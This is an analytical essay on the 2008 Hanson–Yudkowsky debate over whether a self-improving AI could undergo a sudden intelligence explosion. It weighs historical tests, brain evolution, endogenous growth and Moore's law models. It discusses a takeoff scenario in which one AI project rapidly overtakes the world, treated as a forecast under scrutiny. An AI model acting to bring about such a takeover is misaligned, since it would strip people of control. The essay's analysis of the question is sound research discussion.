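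## Hanson's charge that optimization power was untested, and the test against history

Hanson did not need an exact score in bits to make his objection. He wanted to know whether the concept of optimization power had ever helped anyone make sense of a case they already understood. He first raised this in "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism", which he posted on 23 June 2008, the same day as Yudkowsky's "Optimization and the Singularity", and he came back to it in November and December. He never set it out step by step, but it amounts to this:

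1. A forecast can be no better supported than the concepts behind it.
2. A concept earns support by fitting cases that people already know.
3. Nobody had fitted optimization power to any such cases.
4. People who doubted the concept could therefore reasonably rely on growth theory, which economists had fitted to many cases.

In June Hanson presented this conclusion as one Yudkowsky could accept, since the new theory might still turn out to be right, and anyone not yet ready to adopt it could use the older one in the meantime.

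Yudkowsky's replies address different parts of Hanson's argument. He disputed the claim that a forecast is never better supported than its concepts, arguing that a loose forecast can be safer than any exact version of the theory it comes from. He also disputed Hanson's test of whether the concepts fit a case, arguing that Hanson had compared the theory with the wrong quantities, and he offered the evolution of the human brain as a case that they did fit. Finally, he doubted that history favored growth theory over other theories as clearly as Hanson supposed, which bears on the conclusion.

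### Hanson's test

In his June post, Yudkowsky wrote that a few innovations, "like sex or science", change the meta level, meaning the process that does the improving, and that everything goes faster afterwards. Hanson took this as a ranking of innovations by how much they speed up growth. He saw no theoretical argument for the ranking, but he thought he could compare it with history:

| Kind of change | Examples | Expected rise in the growth rate |
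|---|---|---|
| A new optimization process takes over | Natural selection, human brains with culture, an AI that can rewrite itself | Largest |
| An existing process improves | Cells, sex, writing, science | Much smaller |
| A new product makes other products easier to find | Farming, on Yudkowsky's view | Smaller still |

Hanson began with fossils, taking five dramatic events from a published list: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, threads of simple cells 3.5 billion, single cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction among such cells 1.1 billion, and animals 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of the five, presumably cells and sex, are improvements to natural selection, and none is the start of a new optimization process. The beginning of human culture, which should be one of the largest events, is far less noticeable in the fossil record than any of them. Hanson admitted that the record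 is poor, and concluded only that it does not strongly support the ranking.

This half of the test is weak. Natural selection was already at work before the first cell left a fossil, so we can't use fossils to compare life before and after it began. Bones are also poor evidence of culture, because an ape that has learned to talk leaves much the same skeleton as one that hasn't.

Hanson thought that more recent data allowed a clearer test. If culture is a new optimization process and farming is only a new product, then the growth rate should have risen much more when humans appeared than when they began to farm. In his figures, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry raised the growth rate by similar factors, but the figure for humans, which compares animals' brains with the human economy, is doubtful. Farming by itself is stronger evidence, because by his estimate it made growth about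 250 times as fast without changing the human brain.

Hanson also disputed the causes. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as the great improvements to human thinking. Hanson replied that few early farmers could write, and that their writing did little to improve crops. He thought people took up farming once they had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He granted that writing and farming roughly coincided, but on his own model farming became the dominant way of life around 4900 BC, and the earliest known writing dates from about 3300 BC. As for industry, he argued that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that growth sped up when specialists formed networks, which they could not do until the economy was large and dense enough.

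According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, a post LessWrong readers discussed when they reread the debate, the predictions "seem to be false". Hanson made no claim that strong about the fossils, but his view of farming and industry is close to it.

### Yudkowsky's account of farming

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Hanson was reading too much into him. He had not thought of farming when he was thinking of major innovations, which he said showed how differently he and an economist looked at history. He then tried to fit farming into his account. He said it had no direct effect on how people think, but it let the same land feed a hundred times as many people, though less well, so more brains were at work, each perhaps a little worse than before. Once farmers had a surplus, tax collectors took it, and this led to governments, cities and full-time specialists,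 who invented writing.

If the great speed-ups of the past did not come from changes at the meta level, Hanson replied, "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?"

In November Yudkowsky conceded that farming was a watershed. He doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing. He was impressed instead by how settled life led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. He suspected that a person who spends a lifetime on one subject adds more than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it. Hanson said that by "farming" he meant whatever made growth speed up at that time. He found it historically implausible that writing was the main cause. He thought specialization was more promising, but still found it hard to see how it could have been enough.

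Yudkowsky's account of farming is sensible, but he worked it out after hearing about the speed-up. It also abandons the ranking that Hanson tested, because a product that doesn't change the brain can now matter as much as an improvement to thinking if it feeds enough brains or starts a long enough chain of further changes. Abandoning the ranking makes Yudkowsky's view more believable but harder to refute.

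### What should count as progress?

In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky recalled that when he and Hanson met in Oxford, Hanson proposed checking whether the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory fitted recorded growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had "never thought of that at all". He said, as a compliment to Hanson and a joke at his own expense, that it had seemed to him the kind of thing only an economist would try. He used to forecast dates for AI from the growth of computing power, but he gave this up when he realised that the amount of hardware an AI needs depends on how clever its design is. From then on he kept to qualitative predictions.

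Three days later, in "Observing Optimization", Yudkowsky argued that population and output were the wrong things to compare with his theory. For example, if wolves that hunt better but need more food take over, the wolf population falls, so a biologist who measured progress by counting wolves would conclude that evolution had gone backwards. Better weapons may likewise reduce the human population or leave it unchanged. He also recalled a talk in which Warren Buffett or his partner Charlie Munger complained about technical progress in some industries, where competition is so fierce that a company can cut its costs by 30% and see its customers receive all the benefit.

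Biologists had run into this difficulty before him. Until the 1960s, many assumed that evolution progresses and that humans are its highest point. George Williams criticized the usual measures of progress in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). One was complexity, but he pointed out that the "simple" liver fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog. Its young swim until they find a snail, burrow into it and multiply, then wriggle out and settle on grass, where a sheep eats them. The age of a group is no guide to progress either, since fishery biologists feared ancient fish such as the lamprey and the bowfin as very effective competitors.

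Yudkowsky preferred to look at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. He wrote that he would be surprised if sex had no effect on this, but he did not know whether it should also produce more species. Sex should make adaptation faster, but it also keeps a population mixing its genes, which might hold it together as one species. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Observing Optimization*, passed on a one-line summary of the post, roughly that predictions about sex and the rate of evolution are harder to derive than they look.

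In "Sex Speeds Adaptation by Altering the Dynamics of Molecular Evolution" (2016), Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai compared yeast populations that periodically reproduced sexually with populations that reproduced only asexually. The sexual populations adapted faster because they could combine useful mutations from different lines and shed harmful ones that would otherwise have spread alongside the useful ones. This is what Yudkowsky expected, on roughly the measure he proposed. But the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller had argued as early as the 1930s that sex speeds up evolution by combining mutations, so the experiment directly supports population genetics and only indirectly supports the concept of optimization.

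The objection about measures answers Hanson's fossil test well, but it causes trouble for Yudkowsky's own forecast. A foom is about power over the world, and he expected an AI to turn better thinking into better technology very quickly. Yet he wrote in his reply to Hanson that knowledge turns into power only at the "tail end of a very long process", with too many complications for us to learn much about the underlying search from counts of people or grain. If the link is that loose for wolves and farmers, he needed a reason to expect a closer one for an AI. His reason was that an AI thinking at the speed of transistors would get through the process sooner, but nothing in the historical record could confirm this.

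### Rare changes

In "Life's Story Continues", Yudkowsky went through Hanson's five fossil events. He considered sex the clearest case of a change to the evolutionary process, and was willing to include cells as another. He dismissed the threads of simple cells and the first cells with nuclei with "Meh, so what". He thought animals were important because cells with the same genes could now do different jobs, which opened up many new designs, but that natural selection still worked as before. He and Hanson therefore agreed fairly well about how to classify the events, but disagreed about what to expect from the list.

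Yudkowsky expected most large events in the history of life to have nothing to do with the meta level, because changes at that level are rare. A change that speeds up evolution will disappear unless it helps its first few owners leave more descendants almost at once, since natural selection cannot favour a trait for a benefit that arrives a thousand generations later. This is why biologists cannot explain sex just by saying that it makes evolution faster. Even the wheel has evolved only three times that he knew of. In his view, the rarity of such changes doesn't show that they are weak or that evolution was hard to improve on.

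Some biologists already held a similar idea. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight major changes, most of them in how living things store and pass on information. Their list includes the first chromosomes, DNA, cells with nuclei, sex and human language. It resembles Yudkowsky's meta level closely enough to show that his way of dividing up history was less eccentric than Hanson suggested. But they used it to explain how living things became more complex, and did not predict how much each change would speed anything up.

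One reader in the discussion of *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* suggested that the test might also have failed because changes at deeper levels take longer to affect measurable output. A better plough produces more grain the next year, but a better way of finding improvements produces nothing extra at first and raises output only as the additional improvements add up. Its effects may not show for thousands of years, as may have happened with writing. But this explanation would also let a defender credit any speed-up to some earlier change at the meta level, unless the theory also predicts how long the delay should be.

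Yudkowsky denied ever believing that the impact of an innovation depended on how "meta" it was. He wrote that his thesis was that life and technology had come this far without recursion, so people should imagine how much more would happen with it. Hanson then suggested they agree that innovations at the meta level may be bigger on average, but that other things also matter, such as how many new designs an innovation makes possible.

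After the exchange, Hanson's test no longer counted against the theory, but the theory had gained little support. If changes at the meta level are as rare as Yudkowsky thought, the past contains only a handful of them, too few to show much about their usual size. And if nothing before AI was recursive in his sense, the past contains no cases of the kind he was forecasting. This also gives his answer to Hanson's question about why anyone should worry. He inferred a future speed-up from the feedback loop, which he thought was new, rather than from earlier speed-ups.

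Regardless of the test's result, Hanson also thought an AI might have full access to its own program and still lack the wisdom to change it usefully. If so, its ability to rewrite itself, which Yudkowsky treated as the great break with the past, might not be one of the more dramatic transitions.

### How much support does a loose forecast need?

In the comments on "Observing Optimization", Hanson wrote that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to history, he hoped Yudkowsky could connect them to some other data. Otherwise he could not imagine "how you could have much confidence in them". Yudkowsky replied that the answer depends on how much stress he wants to put on them. A forecaster who says that growth will be exponential and puts limits on its doubling time needs a much closer fit to data than one who asks only easy questions. His example of an easy question was whether to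 expect fossil rabbits from before the Cambrian period. Biologists are sure the answer is no, although they cannot predict how fast rabbits evolved.

This is a good point about theories in general. Suppose ten versions of a theory give ten different doubling times, and each has a 10% chance of being right. If all ten imply that growth will speed up, a forecaster can be confident of a speed-up while having little confidence in any one version. The forecast is then better supported than any exact form of the concepts behind it, which contradicts the first step of Hanson's argument. The forecaster still needs evidence that the right version is among the ten, just as biologists had a great deal of evidence for evolution before anyone asked them about rabbits.

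Another of Yudkowsky's easy questions was whether the curves "fall into the narrow range that would permit a smooth soft takeoff", a rise slow enough for people to keep up with. This is much less like the question about rabbits. Suppose each round of self-improvement makes an AI 1% better at the next round. If a round takes a month, the AI doubles its ability in almost six years, and people have time to react. If a round takes an hour, it doubles in three days. With a gain of 10% and monthly rounds, it doubles in a little over seven months. All of these AIs grow without limit, and whether their growth counts as slow depends on the gain per round and the length of a round, which nobody knew in 2008. Yudkowsky could say without any data that both gradual and explosive growth were possible, but to call the gradual range narrow he had to know something about those two numbers.

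Yudkowsky did make qualitative predictions that nearly everyone would accept. If engineers thought a million times faster, he wrote, technology ought to improve faster, and he would be "downright indignant" if it did not. But someone can reach this conclusion without the concept of optimization power. His prediction that one project would overtake the world within weeks did depend on his concepts, and Hanson was right to ask for more support for it.

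Yudkowsky admitted that his theory had many adjustable parts, such as the curve relating search effort to results and the number of good designs near the current one. He said he might have to discard it if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data and made the extra concepts unnecessary. But he did not think Hanson's growth modes were such a model, because they described what happened without explaining why. Hanson was losing patience by then, and said they could not debate much more until Yudkowsky made his main argument.

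### The argument from the human brain

Yudkowsky made it in the first days of December, and it did include an appeal to history. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he treated natural selection as an optimizer with roughly constant resources and efficiency, and asked how its results had changed over time. If good brain designs become rapidly harder to find, each improvement should have taken much longer than the one before. He thought the record contained nothing of the kind:

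- *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*.
- Evolution did not produce ape-like brains soon after the first neurons and then spend hundreds of millions of years on the last stretch to humans.
- A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex, the front part used in planning, about six times.
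- Humans do not need a thousand times as many genes for their brains as chimpanzees, though they can build things that are "a thousand times as neat".

He concluded that the returns on natural selection's search for better brains had not diminished, at least up to the human level, and had probably increased slightly.

The comparison of species roughly holds up on current dates, though all of them are uncertain. Early members of our genus appeared about 2.8 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 2 million, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. The stage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* therefore took about twice as long as the earlier one, not ten times as long. Brains grew from around 600 to 850 cubic centimetres in the earlier stage and from 850 to 1,350 in the later one, so they added volume at about the same rate. Hanson's own figures also support Yudkowsky. In his growth model the largest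 animal brains doubled every 34 million years, whereas our ancestors' brains roughly quadrupled in about six million, a doubling every three million.

In a comment of 4 December, Hanson asked whether the finding was already in the literature or was Yudkowsky's own. If it was new, he thought it quite publishable, though a journal would want more analysis. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether anyone had asked the question before. He pointed out that a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He knew that genes involved in the brain had been under stronger selection in our line, but not a thousand times stronger. He thought this was good enough for his purpose. Hanson answered that a factor of four seemed "far from sufficient" to show that natural selection doesn't run into diminishing returns.

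Hanson did not say why, but there is a good reason. Finding out whether returns diminish requires comparing what goes into a process with what comes out. Brain size is an input, but nobody has a scale of mental ability that covers both chimpanzees and people to measure the output. Returns would be increasing if a brain four times as large were a thousand times as capable, but falling steeply if it were only 20% more capable and that 20% happened to be enough for language. "A thousand times as neat" does not settle the matter, because the neat things people build depend on what thousands of earlier generations learned.

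The assumption of constant effort is also open to question, as Yudkowsky himself noted. Selection on our ancestors' brains may have become stronger, for example because people preferred clever mates or because survival came to depend more on differences in brains. The genetic evidence does not suggest that selection in general was much stronger in our line. "More Genes Underwent Positive Selection in Chimpanzee Evolution Than in Human Evolution" (2007), by Margaret Bakewell, Peng Shi and Jianzhi Zhang, reports signs of positive selection in 233 of about 14,000 genes in chimpanzees and 154 in humans. But these counts do not show how much of the selection in each line acted on the brain.

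At Kimura's estimate of 0.29 bits per generation, selection would have accumulated about 70,000 bits in six million years, or 240,000 generations of 25 years each. That is less than a thousandth of his estimate of the total since the Cambrian. If the figure is even roughly right, a small amount of further selection was enough to turn an ape into a human. The figure cannot confirm that the effort was constant, though, since Kimura assumed a constant rate.

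### The version of 2013

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky rebuilt the argument around "returns on cognitive reinvestment," meaning how much better a mind gets at thinking when it uses its thinking, or additional hardware, to improve itself. He relied less on the size of the human brain and also asked what its growth implied about costs and benefits.

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Larger brains could spread only if they helped their owners leave enough additional descendants to make up for the extra food they required. Brains kept growing for millions of years, so the benefit of a little more brain tissue must have stayed high, and probably rose. The likely reason, which Yudkowsky suggested in 2008, is that better "software", meaning changes in how the brain works, made additional brain tissue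 more useful and so raised the most advantageous brain size.

This uses descendants as the measure, so it needs no scale of mental ability. But descendants are a poor measure of ability when people compete with one another. Being slightly better than one's neighbours at bargaining or forming alliances could lead to many more descendants, even if that slight improvement took a lot more brain. Brains would then keep growing while returns in ability fell. Yudkowsky could hardly rule this out, since he had included politics and "outwitting" in his guess at why human brains evolved.

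He also answered the objection that there are no agreed units for the amount of selection. He argued that only an enormous increase in selection on brains could hide steeply diminishing returns. The fossil dates make this persuasive, because they easily fit an increase of several times but not one of a thousand times. So the argument is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, on which each step towards human intelligence was many times harder than the last, but it leaves milder forms of diminishing returns possible.

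### What researchers have learned about brains

Research on brain scaling has mostly supported the claim that the human brain is not extraordinary hardware. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In "The Human Brain in Numbers" (2009) she reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. She later found that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so larger primate brains don't need more energy per neuron.

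In rodents, unlike in primates, larger brains have larger and more thinly spread neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. Rodents therefore face diminishing returns to brain size, at least in neurons per gram. Our ancestors inherited a better way of building large brains, so the pattern Yudkowsky saw in their record may not apply to other designs.

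His figure for the prefrontal cortex has held up less well. Mariana Gabi and colleagues, in "No Relative Expansion of the Number of Prefrontal Neurons in Primate and Human Evolution" (2016), found that about 8% of the neurons in the cortex are prefrontal in humans and other primates alike. Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) partly disagreed, finding that the prefrontal cortex takes up about 1.2 times as large a share of the cortex in humans as in chimpanzees. Neither result comes near a sixfold enlargement beyond the growth of the whole brain.

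In "Hominin Brain Size Increase Has Emerged from Within-Species Encephalization" (2024), Thomas Püschel and colleagues found that hominin brains grew gradually within each species over about seven million years, and faster in more recent species. This is hard to reconcile with a search that was running out of improvements, and it agrees with Yudkowsky's guess of slightly increasing returns. It fits less well with his suggestion in "Hard Takeoff" that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. He called this "only a light suggestion", since the gap between chimpanzees and humans might equally be the sum of many changes.

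### Whether the human case is typical

Everyone who studies this history belongs to the species that made it through, and this can bias the evidence. Hanson had worked out an example in "Must Early Life Be Easy?" (1998), the manuscript he cited for his list of fossil events. In the example, intelligent life needs two lucky steps within a billion years, one that takes ten billion years on average and another that takes a thousand billion. On the rare planets where both happen in time, each takes about a third of a billion years on average, although one is a hundred times as hard as the other. An observer on such a planet who saw that the later step took no longer than the earlier one would therefore learn almost nothing about how hard the later step was.

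Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to AI in "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012). They thought that such effects weaken arguments from human evolution without making them worthless. For the hominid brain, the effect is probably small. Brains grew through many gradual changes rather than one or two lucky ones, and the change from ape to human could have taken a hundred million years instead of six million and still left time for observers to evolve.

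Culture raises a more serious difficulty. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, and reported the results in "Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition" (2007). The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on tasks that involved learning from others or communicating with them. If this is the main difference, humans owe much of their success to being able to pass on what they learn, and the brain that made this possible need not be vastly better at everything else. The children's brains still had a lot of growing to do, though, so the results may not hold for adults.

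Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew a related conclusion in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). He argued that chimpanzees are unsurprisingly bad at inventing technology, since evolution was not selecting them for it. Once selection began to favour the skills that help people accumulate knowledge, those skills could improve very fast because so many easy improvements remained. But AI developers are trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should leave fewer easy improvements to be found later.

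Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, entirely rejected the comparison with human evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a supposed moment when an AI's abilities suddenly start to improve very quickly across many fields. In human evolution, he wrote, each brain starts learning from scratch and takes billions of learning steps before natural selection takes one, and then the brain and all it has learned are lost. Such a process is bound to speed up sharply once learners can build on what their predecessors learned, as humans did through culture. Developers do not train AI this way, so he thought human evolution was a very bad guide to AI.

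These criticisms mostly weaken the argument that the gap between apes and humans predicts a sudden jump in AI. They are less of a problem for Yudkowsky's other claim, that better brains did not become much harder to find, because that claim is about the steady growth of the brain rather than what people later did with it.

That claim has a gap, however, because natural selection searches blindly, while human programmers and a self-improving AI would search with some understanding. Yudkowsky listed among the "small conceivable loopholes" in his argument the possibility that returns might diminish for an intelligent designer even though they had not for evolution. He thought this contrived, but Hanson considered taking the easiest improvements first "a very fundamental cause of diminishing returns". Later work by Bloom and colleagues gives Hanson's side more weight, since they found research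 getting harder in nearly every field they examined, and the researchers in those fields were intelligent designers. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that those researchers were improving chips and crops, not minds, but then his only evidence for how hard it is to improve a mind would be the evolution of one family of apes.

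## Yudkowsky's counter-charge that past data fit more than one theory

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's concepts deserved the same scrutiny as his own, and on 4 December 2008, the day after Hanson posted "Test Near, Apply Far", he replied with "Underconstrained Abstractions". He agreed that forecasters should check their concepts against known cases where they can, and said he tried to do so himself. But he argued that a concept can pass this check and still give bad forecasts, because other concepts may fit the same cases equally well. He called this problem underconstraint.

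For example, one straight cut through a cake makes two pieces, two cuts can make four, and three cuts (two vertical and one horizontal) can make eight. Someone who knew only these numbers would conclude that every cut doubles the pieces and would expect sixteen from the fourth. But if nobody moves the pieces between cuts, four cuts give at most fifteen pieces and ten cuts give at most 176, whereas doubling would give 1,024. The doubling rule fits the first three cuts perfectly, so a person would need some geometry, not a more careful check of those cuts, to find the error.

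Yudkowsky admitted that he could have exploited this himself. He had given several separate reasons why an AI's growth might suddenly steepen, and they did not all have to be true. If he had relied only on the jump from apes to humans, his story would have been simpler and would have sounded like established fact, because human evolution has already happened. But other explanations would have fitted the same history.

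### Ideas that combine

Yudkowsky had complained that economists say little about where new ideas come from, and readers had pointed him to papers on endogenous growth. In the models he described, people make new ideas by combining old ones. Martin Weitzman's "Recombinant Growth" (1998) is the best-known work of this kind. If there are N ideas and people combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

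N × (N − 1) × (N − 2) ÷ 6

Ten ideas can be combined three at a time in 120 ways, a hundred in 161,700, and a thousand in more than 166 million. The possible combinations soon far outnumber the people who could try them, so progress depends on how many people there are.

Yudkowsky objected that the forecast depends only on this last conclusion. Suppose researchers start with 100 ideas and can try 1,000 combinations a year. There are 161,700 combinations if ideas combine in threes and 4,950 if they combine in pairs. Researchers have more than they can try in a year either way, so their progress is the same. An economist therefore can't use past growth to tell which formula is right, or whether ideas combine at all. Yudkowsky thought the economist should leave out the formula and assume that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. He doubted even that assumption, because he had friends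 in venture capital who would laugh at the notion of an unlimited supply of really good ideas.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was concluding that the whole field was useless as a source of concepts, or that his own concepts were just as good. Yudkowsky answered that endogenous growth might well be a fine theory. He was using it to illustrate the general point that people should know which parts of a concept their data support.

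The spare mathematics does no harm while researchers are scarce, but it could matter a great deal if AI supplied many more of them. If they could try 10,000 combinations a year, they would use up all the pairs in six months, while the threes would last sixteen years, ignoring any new ideas they found. An economist who extended the model to that world would be relying on the one part of it that past growth had never tested.

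### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky added that even when a concept fits the past, there is often more than one way to apply it to the future. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that a human brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second. Moravec extended the trend in computing to predict that a supercomputer would match this by about 2010. In June 2008 IBM's Roadrunner passed a quadrillion calculations a second, about a hundred times Moravec's figure for the brain, but nobody had built a human-level AI.

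According to Yudkowsky, Moravec had written at length about the brain's computing power but much less about whether an AI would need the same amount, or whether AI would arrive with the first supercomputer that powerful. The forecast depended on a hardware trend, for which Moravec had decades of evidence, and on a link between hardware and intelligence, for which he had almost none. Hanson could have made the same criticism, because nobody had vetted the link. But the case also shows how easily a well-tested concept can make an untested step seem credible.

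### Three readings of Moore's law

Moore's law was Yudkowsky's main example. He suggested three things that the steady improvement in chips might show:

- **Progress per year.** Chips improve as time passes, whatever else happens.
- **Rising investment with diminishing returns.** Each improvement is harder than the last, and chip makers keep up the pace by spending more and more on factories and research.
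- **Progress per unit of thought.** Chips improve according to how much thinking researchers do, and researchers think at a certain speed.

The historical record fits all three theories because human brains have always run at about the same speed, so a year on the calendar was also a year of thinking. Yudkowsky admitted that the link between chip progress and thinking was hard to verify, since nobody had observed chimpanzees trying to do chip research. But he found it absurd that chips would have improved on exactly the same schedule if, for fifty years, the researchers' own minds had been running on the latest chips.

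Some illustrative numbers show how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose chips double in power every two years, a growth rate of 0.347 a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2). Then suppose the researchers become software running on the chips, initially at normal human speed, and their number stays the same. Let A be the power of the chips relative to that starting point, so that the researchers think A times as fast as people.

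| What Moore's law describes | Growth rate once researchers run on the chips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progress per year | 0.347 | Chips still double every two years |
| Rising investment with diminishing returns | 0.347 × A^0.8 | Growth without limit in about 3.6 years |
| Progress per unit of thought | 0.347 × A | Growth without limit in about 2.9 years |

If progress depends on thought, the first doubling takes 1.44 years, less than two because the researchers speed up along the way. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.72 years, the one after that 0.36, and so on. All the doublings together take only 2.9 years.

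The figures for rising investment use Jones's growth equation, with λ = 1 and the β of about 0.2 that follows from the figures of Bloom and colleagues. Thinking A times as fast counts as A times as much research effort, but the growing difficulty of the work divides this by A^0.2, which leaves A^0.8. Each doubling is still quicker than the last, though by less than if the difficulty did not grow. In general, if the growth rate is 0.347 × A^n and n is above zero, A becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (0.347 × n) years. No real chip could do that, so the result means only that progress would run into physical limits, or something else the equation leaves out, within a few years.

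Yudkowsky imagined investment rising faster than chip power. If it had, β would be above 1, and growth would slow even with researchers running on their own chips. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort had risen much more slowly than chip density.

So far the example assumes that faster thinking speeds up all the work. In practice researchers have to wait for factories to make test chips and for experiments to finish. Suppose, then, that thinking A times as fast multiplies progress only by A^α. If α is 1/2, researchers who think four times as fast make twice as much progress. The growth rate is now 0.347 × A^(α − 0.2), with these results:

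| α | What happens to chips |
|---|---|
| 1 | Growth without limit in about 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | Growth without limit in about 9.6 years |
| 0.3 | Growth without limit in about 29 years |
| 0.2 | Doubling every two years, as before |
| 0.1 | Growth slows, and ten doublings take 29 years instead of 20 |

Growth accelerates only if α is above 0.2, which means that researchers who thought 32 times as fast would have to make more than twice as much progress.

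Even this threshold depends on λ, which the historical figures don't determine. The growth rates of research effort and chip density fix only the ratio of β to λ, at about 0.2. If λ is 1/2, then β is 0.1 and the threshold also falls to 0.1.

These calculations illustrate the problem and are not forecasts. In 2008 nobody had measured α, because no researcher had ever thought faster than a human. Nobody knew λ for chip research either, and Bloom and colleagues published the figures behind β only nine years later. The example strongly supports Yudkowsky's complaint that past data underconstrain theory, since the same fifty years of chip data are consistent with both no change and an explosion in three years. But it does not show that the explosion is more likely.

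### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

Yudkowsky developed the example the next day in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He began with a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500, and thinks he has discovered the power of compound interest. The friend's total earnings still rise in a straight line, only slightly more steeply, but they would grow exponentially if he kept reinvesting the interest. To test for a strong feedback loop, Yudkowsky suggested imagining that someone unexpectedly receives $10,000 and asking whether it permanently raises that person's earning power.

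The commenter Tim Tyler had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because engineers design chips on computers. Yudkowsky applied his test by imagining that Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that an eighteen-month doubling time would become nineteen months with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, giving them chips from six doublings ahead would multiply the growth rate by 64.

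For engineers who run on their own chips, he let y be the total time they had spent thinking. The speed of the chips is then e^y, and since thinking time builds up at that speed,

dy/dt = e^y

The solution becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the example of progress per unit of thought. Delays would also look shorter from outside. Yudkowsky imagined the engineers getting stuck for ten years of their own time. If they were thinking 256 times as fast as people by then, the rest of the world would see a pause of about two weeks.

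A reader disputed the guess about Intel, saying that modern processors are too complex to make without first simulating them, which would be impossible on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together and still spend only a small fraction of its income on them, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Another reader thought the bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably. If so, α might be well below 1, because engineers presumably have to make circuits to find out whether they work.

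Yudkowsky called his scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He thought it left out the interesting part of an intelligence explosion because the engineers become faster but not smarter.

Hanson still wanted to know what "recursion" meant. He could take it to mean accelerating growth. He could also take it to mean a loop in which each kind of growth encourages the next, but then it was an open question whether a given loop produces acceleration. Yudkowsky said that it meant neither, and that adding recursion means taking a process that follows some curve over time and making its speed depend on its own accumulated output. Hanson asked how, on that definition, Engelbart's laboratory could have been "not recursive enough", since a process either has this feature or doesn't. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not sped up his team enough for it to produce further tools that would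 speed it up again. Hanson replied that he did not know where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one.

In the chip example the threshold is clear, because growth accelerates when the benefit of faster thinking outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. Hanson doubted that a definition from a very simple model would carry over to realistic ones. Even if it does, someone has to measure both quantities to tell whether a real project meets the threshold.

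### Did Hanson meet his own standard?

In the comments under "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether Hanson applied his rule fairly. Yudkowsky said that anyone who criticizes the strength of other people's abstractions should also criticize his own, and that there was "no free lunch in futurism". Hanson replied that there was no free lunch in vetting either, and that "unvetted abstractions cannot be trusted just because it would be convenient to trust them".

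Yudkowsky then asked Hanson to suppose that by 1970 computers could run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. He asked whether Moore's law would have gone differently from then on, which abstractions Hanson was using to answer, and whether hundreds of researchers had vetted them.

Hanson offered his own model as an early, crude attempt at the right approach. He had announced it on a mailing list ten years earlier in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998). Yudkowsky had replied the next day in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 1998), but left aside what he called his "personal objections".

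In the paper itself, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used a standard production function with labour, ordinary computers and other capital, and allowed machines to do human work once they became cheap enough. Growth then follows this formula:

growth = (growth of technology + labour share × population growth + computer share × rate at which computer prices fall) ÷ (1 − capital share − computer share)

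Each share measures how much an input contributes to output. Hanson set labour at 0.25, computers at 0.02 and other capital at 0.5. He assumed that technology grows by 1% a year and population by 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 34.7% a year. This gives

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3%

When machines do all the work that people did, labour's share moves over to computers:

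(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 = 45%

The economy now doubles every eighteen months instead of every sixteen years, largely because owners can add machine workers as quickly as computers get cheaper, while the human population grows slowly.

Yudkowsky read the paper and objected that it did not even mention minds faster than a human's. It also treated the improvement of computers as an outside input, so it could not answer his question about 1970. He doubted that the model was "even remotely on the right track". He asked whether Hanson would consider a standard model with fast researchers added just as good, if it made no more new assumptions than Hanson had made. He said he had a very simple model of this kind. He argued that Hanson had to be able to state any standard he had for excluding new ideas and apply it evenhandedly, because otherwise it might exclude only the models whose conclusions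 he disliked.

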